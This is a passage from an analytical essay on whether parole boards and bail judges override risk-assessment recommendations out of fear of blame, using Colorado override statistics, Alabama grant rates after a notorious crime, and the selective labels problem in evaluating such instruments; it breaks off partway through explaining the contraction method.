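The second row is probably the closest to parole. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that people seldom hold officials to account for being more cautious than advised, which makes *x* small. A recommendation to release then doesn't make an official more willing to release someone, but a recommendation to hold makes her even more reluctant. She would make many cautious overrides and few lenient ones, as Colorado's members do. This match is only weak evidence for the explanation, because honest error correction or punitive values could produce the same pattern.

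McLaughlin and Spiess offer a second, psychological reason for such costs. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and an official may compare her result with what following the advice would have produced. Doing worse than the advice would then hurt her more than doing better would please her. If losses count twice as much as gains, *y* is 9 and *x* is 1, and the thresholds are about 18% and 5%. Such officials would follow advice more in both directions, even if nobody blamed them.

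In the model, the more an official stands to lose by departing from advice, the less she uses information that the instrument lacks, which is a problem if overrides are meant to correct errors. In some cases she would decide better with no advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm give fewer of the recommendations that people follow too readily, or answer "don't know" in uncertain cases. Their results assume that the official and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is. They note that if the two disagree, pressure to follow the advice can improve decisions from the designer's point of view. A legislature that wants more releases than its board grants might therefore reasonably want its release recommendations to be hard to reject.

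Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, models the shielding effect, in which a judge faces a smaller penalty for a failed release if she was following a recommendation. Cutting *B* from 9 to 3 gives the same 25% threshold as setting *x* at 2, because only the ratio of the two penalties matters. Albright then looks at Kentucky, where a June 2011 law began recommending release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk levels. Judges could already get those levels, and officials calculated them the same way as before. For cases near the cut-off, the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30–40%, after an adjustment for judges who had previously ignored the levels.

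So a recommendation can change decisions without adding any information about risk. Albright assumes that the harm judges face is to their reputations, and infers the drop in blame from their behaviour rather than observing it directly. Judges may also have taken the law as a sign of what the state wanted. The effort of overriding the recommendation is a less likely explanation, since a judge could do so by giving the court officer a brief reason over the phone.

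### What officials say about blame

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in the United States. One said that releasing someone who then hurts somebody is "your worst nightmare." Judges in one county spoke of a local newspaper rule, which meant making decisions that would keep them out of tomorrow's paper. Many said public scrutiny made them more worried about releasing high-risk defendants, and Esthappan found no similar process that held them accountable for needlessly detaining low-risk ones.

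One judge admitted citing the risk score to justify a release that the victim opposed, an example of the shielding effect in Albright's model. In court, Esthappan also heard judges say "despite the [risk score]" before giving moral reasons for a decision that went against it.

Other answers fit the simple model less well. One judge insisted that she made her own decisions, but complained that people who disliked them could call her a racist online. If critics make that accusation about harsh decisions, *d* is larger in some courts than the model suggests. Another judge claimed not to care what the public thought of the decisions, only whether they thought the judge was paying attention.

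Esthappan chose the courts partly for convenience and interviewed judges who had agreed to take part, so the interviews cannot show how common such fears are. Bail judges also differ from parole boards because they decide within minutes, and about people who have not yet been convicted.

In interviews with The Marshall Project, parole officials described outside pressure on their decisions. Thomas Grant, a former member of New York's board, said that members who take a controversial stand in a case the media are following generally lose their seats. The *Daily News* had attacked him by name for voting to release people who had killed police officers, and he did not get a second term. Catherine McVey, a former chair of Pennsylvania's board, said that the heaviest pressure to be conservative came from victims' groups. The chairman of Alabama's board said that protests from the governor and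 other officials affected the outcome almost every time.

Journalists chose these accounts for a story about failing boards, so they are not a representative sample, and some officials gave other reasons for caution. Donna Sytek, who chaired New Hampshire's board, said that its most common reason for holding back people with decent scores was that they had no money to fall back on or no safe place to live. Her explanation is about risk, and a housing programme could test it. Janet Barton, who managed operations for Missouri's board, said that she sometimes made up the reason on a refusal form when the board's real reason was that it did not believe in parole for people like the applicant. She was describing prejudice against a type of prisoner, which need not involve fear of blame. Officials may also dread a failed release because they would feel responsible. *I've Had Cases That Have Gone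 in the Wrong Direction*, the title of a qualitative study of parole work, suggests such distress.

### Fear of blame or concern for safety?

A board member who believes that a failed release does nine times as much harm as a needless refusal also has a threshold of 10%. She may be wrong about the harms, but her decisions are not defensive, even if she releases the same people as a colleague who thinks only of keeping her job.

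The reasons that boards record do little to show whether a refusal came from fear of blame, a wish to punish or sincere caution. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, by Heller, Green and colleagues, reviewed interviews in which New York's board had refused parole. They wrote the report for the Vera Institute of Justice, which wants the state to adopt presumptive parole. The board cited the original crime in 90% of the refusals and vague worries about public safety in 40%, often giving more than one reason.

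Cases where the risk of blame changes but the danger to the public does not are more informative. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studies bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Concern for safety should not depend on the election calendar. However, the comparison measures only the extra caution before a vote, which a judge might defend as respect for what voters want. Her caution during the rest of her term could come from fear of blame, conviction or both.

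Officials' reactions to violent crimes committed by other people offer a similar test. Albright notes that Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. A defensive official might do this to avoid blame, but a sincere one might do it too if the crime made her think that all releases were riskier than she had believed. Her caution should fade as she sees that other releases are no more dangerous than before, whereas a defensive official's should fade when the press loses interest. Alabama's parole decisions after 2018 raise the same question.

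Parole decisions near the end of a sentence also help distinguish officials who care about safety from those who fear blame. In many states, prisoners who serve their full term leave without supervision, as one in five state prisoners did in 2012, according to The Marshall Project. An official who cares about safety has to consider the crimes they might commit afterwards, which gives her a reason to parole some of them a year early so that someone supervises them. A defensive official has no such reason, because nobody will blame her for a release that the law required. If a board keeps denying these prisoners parole until their sentences end, and its members believe that supervision prevents crime, concern for safety is a poor explanation for the denials.

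## Records of parole overrides in Colorado and other states

Colorado's records show how often parole board members override the instrument's recommendations, in which cases and for what stated reasons. In fiscal 2023 (July 2022 to June 2023), the instrument made a recommendation in 3,553 regular hearings. According to Ford, it recommended release in 1,967 of them, and the board refused release in 934 of those cases, a cautious override rate of 47.5%. It recommended deferral in the other 1,586, and the board granted release in 151, a lenient override rate of 9.5%.

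The instrument recommended 1,967 releases, and the board granted 1,184. The difference of 783 equals the number by which cautious overrides exceeded lenient ones, because each cautious override removes a release and each lenient one adds a release. The board made 151 lenient overrides, releasing people the matrix would have held, and 151 of the cautious overrides offset them. The other 783 cautious overrides made the board stricter overall than the commission that designed the matrix. The board could have been stricter because it had unfavorable information about individual prisoners, or because it set a lower limit on the risk it would accept.

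### Where the overrides fall

The table gives the share of people in each cell of the matrix whom the board released. An asterisk marks the cells where the instrument recommends deferral.

| Risk | High readiness | Medium readiness | Low readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 81.5% | 52.2% | 26.0% |
| Low | 76.1% | 38.5% | 4.0%* |
| Medium | 64.6% | 32.9% | 6.1%* |
| High | 73.4% | 17.5%* | 4.1%* |
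| Very high | 38.3%* | 14.7%* | 2.4%* |

Readiness seems to matter more to the board than risk. The board released 38.3% of the very-high-risk people with high readiness but only 26.0% of the very-low-risk people with low readiness. A board that accepted the risk levels and had a low threshold for denying parole would not do that. Members may think that untreated addiction or a poor parole plan predicts danger better than the risk level does. But three of the five readiness items are the member's own ratings, and a member who has already decided to release someone may rate that person's plan generously.

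The asymmetry is just as visible among low-risk people whose readiness levels put them on either side of the line between the two recommendations. The board refused to release 61.5% of those with medium readiness, for whom the instrument recommends release, and released 4.0% of those with low readiness, for whom it recommends against release.

### Other ways of counting

Some of the 934 refusals look like weaker rejections of the instrument's advice than others. The largest group was 325 people with very low risk but low readiness. At every other risk level in the matrix, low readiness leads to a recommendation to defer, so a board member who refused these people parole disagreed with the commission about only one cell.

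The board also issued 378 refusals that deferred people to their mandatory release date, which it can do when that date is no more than 14 months away. Some of these may overlap with the 325. The board told Ford that complex processing restricted it from granting releases so close to the date. The earlier argument that concern for safety does not easily explain late refusals is weaker in Colorado, because the board sets parole conditions for people who leave on the mandatory date, so a refusal usually only delays their supervision.

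The next table recalculates both rates from Ford's counts.

| Cases counted | Cautious rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|
| All regular hearings | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| Leaving out very low risk with low readiness | 39.9% | 9.5% |
| Not counting deferral to the mandatory date as a cautious override | 28.3% | 9.5% |
| Only the clearest candidates for release and for deferral | 37.7% | 8.3% |
| Regular hearings with an interview | 50.0% | 9.8% |
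| Regular hearings decided from the file alone | 40.6% | 6.3% |
| Full-board reviews | 27.9% | 43.4% |
| Regular hearings and full-board reviews together | 40.2% | 13.4% |

In the fourth row, the clearest candidates for release have low or very low risk and medium or high readiness. The clearest candidates for deferral have high or very high risk and medium or low readiness. The board refused more than a third of the first group and released about a twelfth of the second, so borderline cases do not account for the asymmetry.

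The file reviews help test whether board members learn something in hearings that the instrument misses. Nobody interviewed the prisoner in these 655 cases, yet the board refused 215 of the 529 people recommended for release. Face-to-face impressions cannot explain those refusals, although the files may contain facts that the instrument omits. However, the board deferred 181 of the 215 to the mandatory date and only 34, or 6.4% of those recommended for release, to another hearing. Among interviewed people recommended for release, the share deferred to another hearing was 36.3%. The difference might mean that interviews reveal unfavorable information. But the two groups are not alike, because the law allows file reviews mainly for people who are low risk or near the end of their sentences.

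Full-board reviews reverse the pattern. In fiscal 2023 the full board released 89 of the 205 people who would have stayed in prison under the instrument's recommendation. Sharing a decision may make each member less afraid of blame, which would fit the defensive account of caution. But the cases also differ. Of these people, 92% had medium or high readiness, compared with 58% in regular hearings. Members may also screen cases before the full board sees them. Ford describes members doing this with people labelled sex offenders, refusing those they think unsuitable at the first hearing and sending the rest to the full board. If members do the same with other prisoners, the full board would see many people whom a colleague already viewed favourably. Across all cases with a recommendation, including full-board reviews, the rate of cautious overrides is still three times the rate of lenient ones.

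These figures exclude the 1,047 decisions about people labelled sex offenders, of whom the board released 22.4%, and 98 cases in which members bypassed the instrument. Ford also counts some people as released even though their release still depended on a condition, such as finishing a treatment programme, when the fiscal year ended. The board could reverse its decision if they failed to meet the condition, so some of the 151 lenient overrides may not have led to an early release.

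### Eleven years of overrides

Ford applied the same selection rules to every year since fiscal 2013, so the years are comparable. The override rates below are 100% minus his agreement rates.

| Fiscal year | Instrument recommended release | Board released | Cautious rate | Lenient rate | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.6% | 39.2% | 42.1% | 17.6% | 69.3% |
| 2014 | 49.8% | 32.3% | 45.1% | 9.9% | 72.6% |
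| 2015 | 51.5% | 32.5% | 45.1% | 8.7% | 72.6% |
| 2016 | 53.7% | 35.8% | 42.5% | 10.7% | 72.2% |
| 2017 | 48.8% | 35.4% | 40.8% | 12.7% | 73.6% |
| 2018 | 50.4% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 18.0% | 73.0% |
| 2019 | 52.2% | 49.6% | 28.0% | 25.2% | 73.3% |
| 2020 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 21.6% | 31.9% | 73.5% |
| 2021 | 57.1% | 55.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% | 70.3% |
| 2022 | 54.2% | 39.3% | 40.8% | 15.8% | 70.6% |
| 2023 | 55.4% | 33.3% | 47.5% | 9.5% | 69.5% |

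Overall agreement barely changed between 2017 and 2020, going from 73.6% to 73.5%. But the cautious rate almost halved as the board accepted more release recommendations, and the lenient rate more than doubled as it rejected more deferral recommendations. These changes offset each other, so tracking only overall agreement would have missed them.

In fiscal 2020 lenient overrides outnumbered cautious ones by 747 to 574, according to Ford's original report for that year. In fiscal 2021 the lenient rate was still higher than the cautious rate, but cautious overrides slightly outnumbered lenient ones because the instrument recommended more releases than deferrals. In fiscal 2022 the board made about three times as many cautious overrides as lenient ones, 723 to 237 by Ford's count. The cautious rate for 2023 is the highest in the series.

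Ford attributes the rise in releases after 2017 to an effort to find more suitable candidates, which was tied to measures for managing the prison population and, in fiscal 2020 and 2021, to COVID-19. The release rate had already risen from 35.4% in fiscal 2017 to 49.6% in the year to June 2019, about two-thirds of the increase to 2020, before the governor declared an emergency in March 2020. Board members cited COVID-19 considerations in 508 of the 5,077 releases that Ford recorded in fiscal 2020, across all types of hearing. The legislature had meanwhile passed several laws on prison numbers, one of which allowed the board to refuse certain low-risk applicants only by a majority vote of the full board. It had also enlarged the board from seven members to nine in May 2019, so some of the change may reflect the board's new membership.

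Ford suggests two possible causes for the return to caution: a different mix of prisoners after the pandemic, and the end of temporary release practices. The matrix can be used to partly test the first. Between fiscal 2020 and fiscal 2023, the release rate fell in all fifteen cells. Among low-risk people with medium readiness, for example, it fell from 78.0% to 38.5%, and among very-high-risk people with high readiness, from 83.5% to 38.3%. If the board had released people from each cell in 2023 at the 2020 rate, it would have released about 56% overall, almost the same share as in 2020. It actually released 33%. Changes in scored risk and readiness therefore explain almost none of the fall. The 2023 prisoners might have been worse in ways the instrument does not measure, but to explain the fall they would have had to become much worse in every cell within three years.

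A simpler explanation is that the board's release threshold moves. Crowding and infection both raise it by making a needless refusal more harmful. A higher threshold should produce fewer cautious overrides and more lenient ones, as happened up to 2020. When the pressure eases, the threshold falls and both changes reverse. This would be value injection in the neutral sense, since the board would be changing how it weighs the two errors rather than what it knows about the prisoners. It could be a reasonable response to an epidemic in prisons.

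In both 2020 and 2023, members may still have used real information to choose among people in the same cell. But at least part of the 47.5% depends on the year a prisoner applied. The series doesn't isolate the effect of fear of blame, and Alabama's response to a notorious crime is a better test of it.

### The reasons that members record

Colorado's parole board members usually give several reasons for an override. For the 934 cautious overrides in fiscal 2023, they entered 3,567 reasons, which Ford sorted into seven groups. The last column of the table shows whether each group concerns predicting reoffending or some other aim.

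| Group of reasons | Share of cautious overrides | What members wrote about | Prediction or another aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 83.6% | Failures on earlier parole, prison misconduct, substance use, high risk scores, the crime itself | Mostly prediction, but citing the crime can express a wish to punish |
| Treatment | 52.1% | Treatment unfinished or not begun | Prediction |
| Parole plan | 30.0% | Weak arrangements for housing, work or support | Prediction |
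| Attitude | 28.6% | Denying responsibility, playing down the crime, lying about the record | Either |
| Time | 23.8% | Too little time served for the crime, or a release date close at hand | Punishment or administration |
| Settling in the community | 16.1% | More time needed in a community corrections placement | Prediction |
| Programmes | 13.4% | Courses unfinished, or more life skills and job training needed | Prediction |

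Taken at face value, most of these reasons support the error correction account. Only the time group includes an openly punitive reason, and it also includes cases where the release date was near. But the risk group combines the crime of conviction with recent misconduct, so the totals don't show how many of those 781 refusals were about what the prisoner might do rather than what he had done.

Several of the reasons also repeat factors that the instrument already counts, such as recent misconduct, treatment and the parole plan. Among the 446 refused people who were the clearest candidates for release, members cited treatment in 52.5% of cases and the parole plan in 31.6%. If those concerns had already lowered the readiness score, citing them adds information only if the member knows something more specific than the rating could express, such as a relapse last month. A member who repeats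 a factor may just be giving it more weight than the commission did.

For the 151 lenient overrides, members most often cited a good parole plan (69.5%), followed by treatment (47.7%), lower or mitigated risk (47.0%), personal growth (41.7%) and success in the community (41.1%). They cited enough time served or a near release date in only 6.0%. Members therefore justified releases mainly by prospects and progress, and refusals mainly by risk, a category that includes the prisoner's past. A score built on old convictions would miss some of the reasons for release. How the released people fared would directly test the members' judgment, but Ford's annual figures do not follow them after release.

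After full-board reviews, members often entered "full Board decision" as the reason, which explains nothing. It was the only reason recorded for 22 of the 89 lenient overrides and 17 of the 325 cautious ones. Ford points out that the form works poorly for a group because four members may agree on a result for different reasons. A member deciding alone can also write a reason that sounds acceptable, as Missouri's former operations manager admitted doing. The recorded reasons are therefore better evidence of what members consider a legitimate ground for refusal than of why they decided as they did.

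### Why Texas and West Virginia are hard to compare

An override rate depends on what the recommendation already includes. Texas law bases the state's parole guidelines on both the likelihood of success on parole and the seriousness of the offence. The board combines the two into a score from 1 to 7, with 7 for the best candidates. A prisoner who is unlikely to reoffend can therefore receive a middling score because of his crime. If a Texas panel then refuses him parole for the same crime, it counts the crime twice. In Colorado the crime enters the instrument only as a predictor, so a board member who wants to punish a prisoner for it has to override the recommendation.

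Texas has also attached recommended approval rates to its score levels, rather than a recommendation for each person. Suppose the recommended rate for a level is 60% and a panel approves 45 of 100 people. The panel is 15 approvals short, but no particular refusal is an override. A panel that approved 60 would match the guideline even if it chose the 60 most dangerous people. These figures can show that a board is stricter than its guidelines, but they can't show swaps like the 151 in Colorado.

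West Virginia scores prisoners on the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a successor to the inventory that Colorado uses for readiness. West Virginia's version combines criminal history with needs such as drug problems, employment and companions in a single risk level. Someone with a short record and a serious addiction could be very low risk but unready in Colorado's matrix, while in West Virginia the addiction would raise his risk level. If both boards refused him on the same facts, the refusal might count as a cautious override in Colorado and as agreement with the score in West Virginia. A low risk level is also not an advisory recommendation unless some rule links it to release. Without such a rule, a board that refuses many low-risk people may well be cautious, but its refusals cannot be compared with Colorado's 47.5%.

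## Parole decisions after notorious crimes and changes in political pressure

When someone on parole commits a notorious crime, board members become more afraid of blame but learn little about the prisoners already waiting for hearings. A sudden rise in refusals is therefore evidence that members are refusing parole to protect themselves from blame, provided that the board's membership, the law and the mix of cases have stayed the same. In practice, at least one of these usually changes too.

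### Alabama after the Guntersville killings

Jimmy O'Neal Spencer was charged with killing two women and a child in Guntersville, Alabama, in July 2018, eight months after the state's board paroled him. Governor Kay Ivey and Attorney General Steve Marshall pressed board members to stop releasing people, according to *Reforms for Alabama's Troubled Parole Board Remain Elusive, Despite Bipartisan Support* (Gill, 2025). Lyn Head, a former chair of the board, later said she had denied more cases because she was afraid of losing her job. Officials rarely admit to defensive decisions so plainly. In 2019 a new law gave Ivey more control over who sat on the three-member board, and Head resigned. That October Ivey replaced her with Leigh Gwathney, a senior prosecutor from Marshall's office.

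The table comes from the *September 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) and *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026) of the Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles, the agency that supports the board. Alabama's fiscal year ends on September 30. The last column covers pardons, which restore rights such as voting to people who have finished their sentences or spent at least three years on parole.

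| Fiscal year | Parole hearings | Paroles granted | Parole grant rate | Pardon grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,998 | 3,847 | 55% | 73% |
| 2018 | 6,993 | 3,730 | 53% | 80% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 1,368 | 31% | 79% |
| 2020 | 2,708 | 548 | 20% | 41% |
| 2021 | 4,232 | 648 | 15% | 27% |
| 2022 | 4,002 | 409 | 10% | 57% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 312 | 8% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2,786 | 565 | 20% | 63% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 589 | 23% | 67% |
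| 2026, to June | 2,214 | 455 | 21% | 76% |

Cason reported in *Alabama parole rate far short of board's own recommended guidelines* that the 15% rate in fiscal 2021 was less than half the 37% average for the previous ten years. By then the rate had been falling for three years.

The parole rate fell by more than 20 points in fiscal 2019, before Gwathney took over, so her appointment cannot explain the first drop. The pardon rate stayed at 79% that year. A pardon does not release anyone from prison, so members who feared another case like Spencer's had less reason to refuse one. Members who had simply become more punitive would probably have granted fewer of both. The board did so in Gwathney's first two years, which suggests that the new chair brought stricter views as well as caution about releases. The pandemic also began during those years. Pardons recovered from fiscal 2022, while paroles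 kept falling.

Members grew more cautious for five years, even as the news faded, which suggests they weren't only reacting to it. Board members serve six-year terms, so an appointment can outlast the scandal that prompted it. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Alabama watched hearings in the summer of 2023, and Gill reports that Gwathney voted against release in 245 of 251 cases.

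The recovery also followed changes in the board's membership. Ivey appointed Gabrelle Simmons, a long-serving bureau employee, in August 2023, five weeks before the start of the fiscal year in which the grant rate rose from 8% to 20%. The board has three members, so one new member can change the majority. Gill points instead to scrutiny from lawmakers and the press, which could have made needless refusals riskier for the members. But scrutiny had no lasting effect the following year. Legislators questioned Gwathney sharply in October 2024 (Alabama Public Radio, 2024), and the grant rate was 30% in November but had fallen to 15% by April.

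In July 2025 Ivey replaced Gwathney with Hal Nash, a former corrections deputy in a sheriff's office, and the monthly grant rate rose from 18% to 29%. Nash missed the first two days of hearings after his appointment. Alabama Political Reporter (2025) found that the other members granted 32.4% of requests on those days, so the increase began before he took part.

### Whether the prisoners had changed

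Defenders of the low rates say that the people now coming before the board are more dangerous. The head of a victims' group told Cason that 83% of Alabama's prisoners were serving time for violent crimes. Cam Ward, who directs the bureau, says in Alabama Daily News' *Amid legislative pressure, Alabama parole board proposes new release guidelines* (2025) that sentencing reforms have kept many minor offenders out of prison, and that the grant rate will therefore never return to 50%.

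The yearly totals allow a rough test of this explanation. The board held 3,202 fewer hearings in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2018. If the 2018 board would have released everyone in those missing cases, removing them from the 2018 figures leaves 528 grants in 3,791 hearings, or 14%. The actual rate in 2023 was 8%, so losing that many good candidates would not explain the whole fall unless the remaining candidates had also become worse. The same calculation for fiscal 2019 gives 27%, below the actual 31%, so the first drop could have come entirely from a change in who got a hearing, although Head's account of her own votes makes that unlikely.

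Other figures suggest that members were not deciding mainly on the chance of reoffending. In fiscal 2025 the board granted parole to 26% of low-risk applicants, 25% of moderate-risk applicants and 18% of high-risk applicants. It granted 34% of applications from people convicted of non-violent crimes and 11% from those convicted of violent ones. A member might defend that difference on the grounds that another violent crime would do more harm than a non-violent one. One would also expect the difference if members wanted to punish violence or avoid scandal.

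Opposition at the hearing seems to have made parole much less likely. Alabama Smart Justice's *Parole Watch Report* counted 209 hearings at which the attorney general's office or the victims' group objected, and the board granted parole in seven. But the objectors may have picked the worst cases, and Alabama Smart Justice campaigns against the board's practices. A newer ACLU analysis, which Holmes (2026) describes in *Parole applicants' low-risk status has little effect on outcomes*, also found that opposition sharply reduced the chance of release.

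Some refusals are hard to explain by the prisoner's danger to the public. In January 2023, Alabama's parole board denied parole to a 71-year-old woman who used a wheelchair and had end-stage kidney failure, according to Alabama Public Radio's *No parole for 90% of Alabama inmates* (2023). The state's attorney general defended the board's low rate of granting parole by saying that its "paramount duty" was public safety.

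### Two meanings of "conformance"

In 2020 the board adopted advisory guidelines that assign points for the seriousness of the crime, the risk of reoffending, prison conduct, programmes, plans for release, and community support or opposition. They recommend release for a total of 0 to 7 points and refusal for 8 or more. They recommended release for 76% of applicants in fiscal 2021 and 79% in fiscal 2025. In 2021 the bureau had not yet tested the guidelines' predictive accuracy, so these percentages do not prove that so many people were safe to release. But the guidelines already count the crime and community opposition, so members who refused recommended applicants for those reasons gave these factors extra weight.

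The bureau publishes a "conformance rate", meaning how often the board follows the guidelines, and has calculated it in two ways. The table shows the results of both. The fifth column adds the percentage of cases in which parole was granted and the percentage not recommended for release, assuming that the board granted parole only to people the guidelines favoured. The last column divides grants by recommended grants.

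| Period | Granted | Recommended for release | Published conformance | Agreement over all cases | Grants divided by recommended grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 9% | 78% | 31% | 31% | 12% |
| July 2020 | 21% | 69% | 52% | 52% | 30% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 15% | 76% | 39% | 39% | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 23% | 79% | 29% | 44% | 29% |
| September 2025 | 29% | 79% | 37% | 50% | 37% |

The 2020 figures come from the bureau's *Parole Guideline Conformance Rate by Month* (2020), and those for fiscal 2021 come from Cason. They match the percentage of all cases in which the board's decision agreed with the guidelines' recommendation, although the year-to-date figure for 2020, 48%, is two points higher than this calculation gives. The 2025 report still defines conformance this way, but the 2025 figures match the number of paroles granted divided by the number recommended. In September 2025,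 for example, the board granted 53 paroles and the guidelines recommended 144, which gives 37%.

Between fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2025, the board moved closer to its guidelines by either method, applied consistently. Comparing the published 39% for fiscal 2021 with the 29% for fiscal 2025 gives the opposite impression because the two figures were calculated by different methods.

The cautious override rate was about 80% in fiscal 2021 and at least 71% in fiscal 2025, compared with a peak of 47.5% in Colorado. Lenient overrides were very rare in fiscal 2021, since each one would have lowered agreement below 39%. Allowing for rounding, the board released at most about 3% of the people whom the guidelines would have refused. The lenient override rate can't be worked out from the 2025 ratio, which counts every grant, whether or not the guidelines recommended it.

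### New guidelines, similar decisions

Alabama law requires a review of the parole guidelines every three years. In 2025 the legislature made part of the board's funding depend on a revision, and the new version took effect on September 14. According to the board's *Alabama Parole Board Releases Revised Guidelines* (2025), the new version gave slightly more weight to the severity of the crime, gave more weight to repeated violence in prison, added credit for education, and created a neutral category for evenly balanced cases.

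The effect was much larger than "slightly" suggests. The bureau's *October 2025 Monthly Statistical Report* (2025) shows that the guidelines recommended release in 79% of cases in September 2025 and 6% in October, the first full month under the new version. The board's decisions changed far less. It granted 21% of applications between October and June, down from 23% in the previous fiscal year. An unofficial tally in ALPRP's *Alabama Corrections Data & Accountability* (2026) puts the rate at 20.3% through August.

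The bureau now reports a "concurrence rate", which was 87% for the year to June 2026. The guidelines had moved towards the board's decisions, so the rise from 29% is less of an improvement than it looks. State Representative Chris England had objected to the draft guidelines for this reason. "We shouldn't be creating guidelines to increase our conformance rate," he said in Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Bureau of Pardons and Paroles releases May statistics*.

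The board now grants parole more often than its guidelines suggest, 21% against 13%. Many of the extra grants may have gone to people in the neutral category, so they are not necessarily lenient overrides. Refusals remain common among the few applicants whom the guidelines still favour. The board followed about 62% of the suggested grants in October and 40% in November, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama parole grant rate remains low in November report* (2025). Each month's figure covers only about 20 people.

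The revision may have made the board stricter for a while. Its grant rate fell from 29% in September to 17% in October. The share of hearings about violent crimes rose from 52% to 66%, but that change would have lowered the grant rate only to 25% if the board had kept granting parole in violent and other cases at September's rates. By May 2026 the grant rate had risen to 31%, after one member had left for a job at the bureau.

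### New governors in Louisiana and Virginia

Parole decisions can also shift sharply when an election changes who appoints the board. Louisiana's board freed 858 prisoners in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after, a 78% drop. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). Releases fell from about 48% of hearings to 26%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so fewer hearings account for roughly three-quarters of the drop in releases and stricter decisions for the rest.

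A 2024 law requires applicants to have a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one and a low-risk rating from a computerised score, so the people who still got hearings should have been safer, on average, than earlier applicants. Yet the board refused a larger share of them. Landry had by then appointed five of its seven members, and he has said they should prioritise the recommendations of victims and law enforcement. His appointees may have agreed with him, in which case the refusals reflect stated values rather than fear. The law also uses the score in a way that favours refusal, because a higher score bars a prisoner from parole, while a low one secures only a hearing.

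In Virginia the change went the other way. The Virginia Parole Board's *Annual Consideration/Reason Statistics* show that it granted parole to one of the 326 people it considered in January 2025. The grant rate for that year was about 1.2%, and it has been around 10% since a board appointed by Governor Abigail Spanberger took office in March 2026. These figures come from an opinion piece by two state delegates and two sheriffs, which Potomac Local News summarises in *Kilgore, Austin and two sheriffs call for parole transparency* (2026). The four criticise the board and want the state to publish more, including each member's vote. Published votes would make it easier to blame a member for a release that failed, but they would not show which refusals had been needless.

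In Massachusetts, too, a new board made the stricter decisions after Dominic Cinelli's crime. These episodes show that a parole board's members can matter as much to its decisions as the prisoners it considers, but we cannot tell from them how the former members would have responded to the same pressure.

### Large falls without a scandal

Grant rates can also fall sharply without a notorious crime or a new governor. The number of people released on discretionary parole in Alaska fell by 79% between 2019 and 2022, almost the same drop as Louisiana's. Steve Meyer, a board member since 2016, told legislators that the state had repealed a sentencing reform and that during the pandemic many applicants could not complete the programmes the board looks for, according to Alaska Public Media's *Lawmakers question low rates of parole at board member confirmation hearing* (2026). He was asking the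 legislators to confirm him for another term, so he had little reason to mention fear of blame. But his account is plausible, and denials fell from 59% of applicants in 2024 to 45% in 2025.

California's grant rate fell from 39% in 2018 to below 25% in 2025. Experts CalMatters interviewed for *Many California prisoners get a second chance* (2026) could not attribute the fall to any one cause. The state had made more young offenders and older prisoners eligible for parole, and annual hearings rose from 5,226 to about 8,000. Many of the older prisoners had spent decades with little hope of release and little access to programmes, and now struggle to show the insight and remorse the board expects. California's rate took seven years to fall 14 points, while Alabama's fell more than 20 points in one year. A sudden fall is better evidence that a board is responding to blame, because a prison population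 usually changes slowly.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* made a cleaner comparison because it followed the same bail judges, under the same law, before and after an election. A similar study of parole would compare each Alabama board member's votes on similar cases before and after July 2018. If members who stayed on the board became stricter within weeks, new appointments could not explain that change.

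## Selective labels: judging refusals whose outcomes are never seen

A sudden fall in grant rates can suggest that fear or new appointments changed a board's decisions, but it can't show whether the people the board refused were dangerous. The outcome a score is supposed to predict, called the "label", exists only for people whom officials chose to release. This is known as the selective labels problem.

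D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while advising a small-loans company on automating its decisions. If a loan officer had approved someone the algorithm would have turned down, the company could check the repayment records to see which decision was right. If the officer had turned down someone the algorithm would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. In parole, cautious overrides are like those rejected loans.

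### A score that passes its own test

Suppose 1,000 prisoners have identical files. At their hearings, 300 of them talk about taking revenge on a witness. The police would rearrest 60% of these 300 if they were released, and 20% of the other 700. A strict board member refuses all 300 and refuses 100 of the others for reasons unrelated to risk. She releases the remaining 600, and the police rearrest 120 of them.

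A statistician with only the files and arrest records builds a score that gives all 1,000 people a 20% risk of rearrest. He tests it on released people he left out when building it, and it passes because 20% of them were rearrested. He then predicts that 80 of the 400 refused people would have been rearrested if released, and concludes that they were no more dangerous than the people she released. In fact, 200 of the 400, or 50%, would have been rearrested.

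His records would look the same if nobody had made a threat and she had refused 400 people at random. Testing the score on more released people would not help him tell the two situations apart.

Statisticians call a fact like the threats an unobserved confounder, because it affects both the decision and the outcome but is missing from the data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such facts makes a score's predictions and its evaluation misleading. Even without unobserved confounders, a common correction can fail. It gives extra weight to released people who resemble the refused, which works only if every kind of person has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely true, because officials may all agree to refuse certain people,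 whose outcomes then never enter the data.

### Borrowing outcomes from lenient officials

A strict official might refuse a prisoner whom a lenient one would release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses these differences in leniency in a method called contraction. The method assumes that cases are assigned to officials as if at random, so that each official sees the same mix of people, even on facts missing from their files.

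Suppose a lenient colleague hears another 1,000 prisoners just like the first. He releases 850 of them, including 150 who made threats, and the police rearrest 230. Contraction then works as follows:

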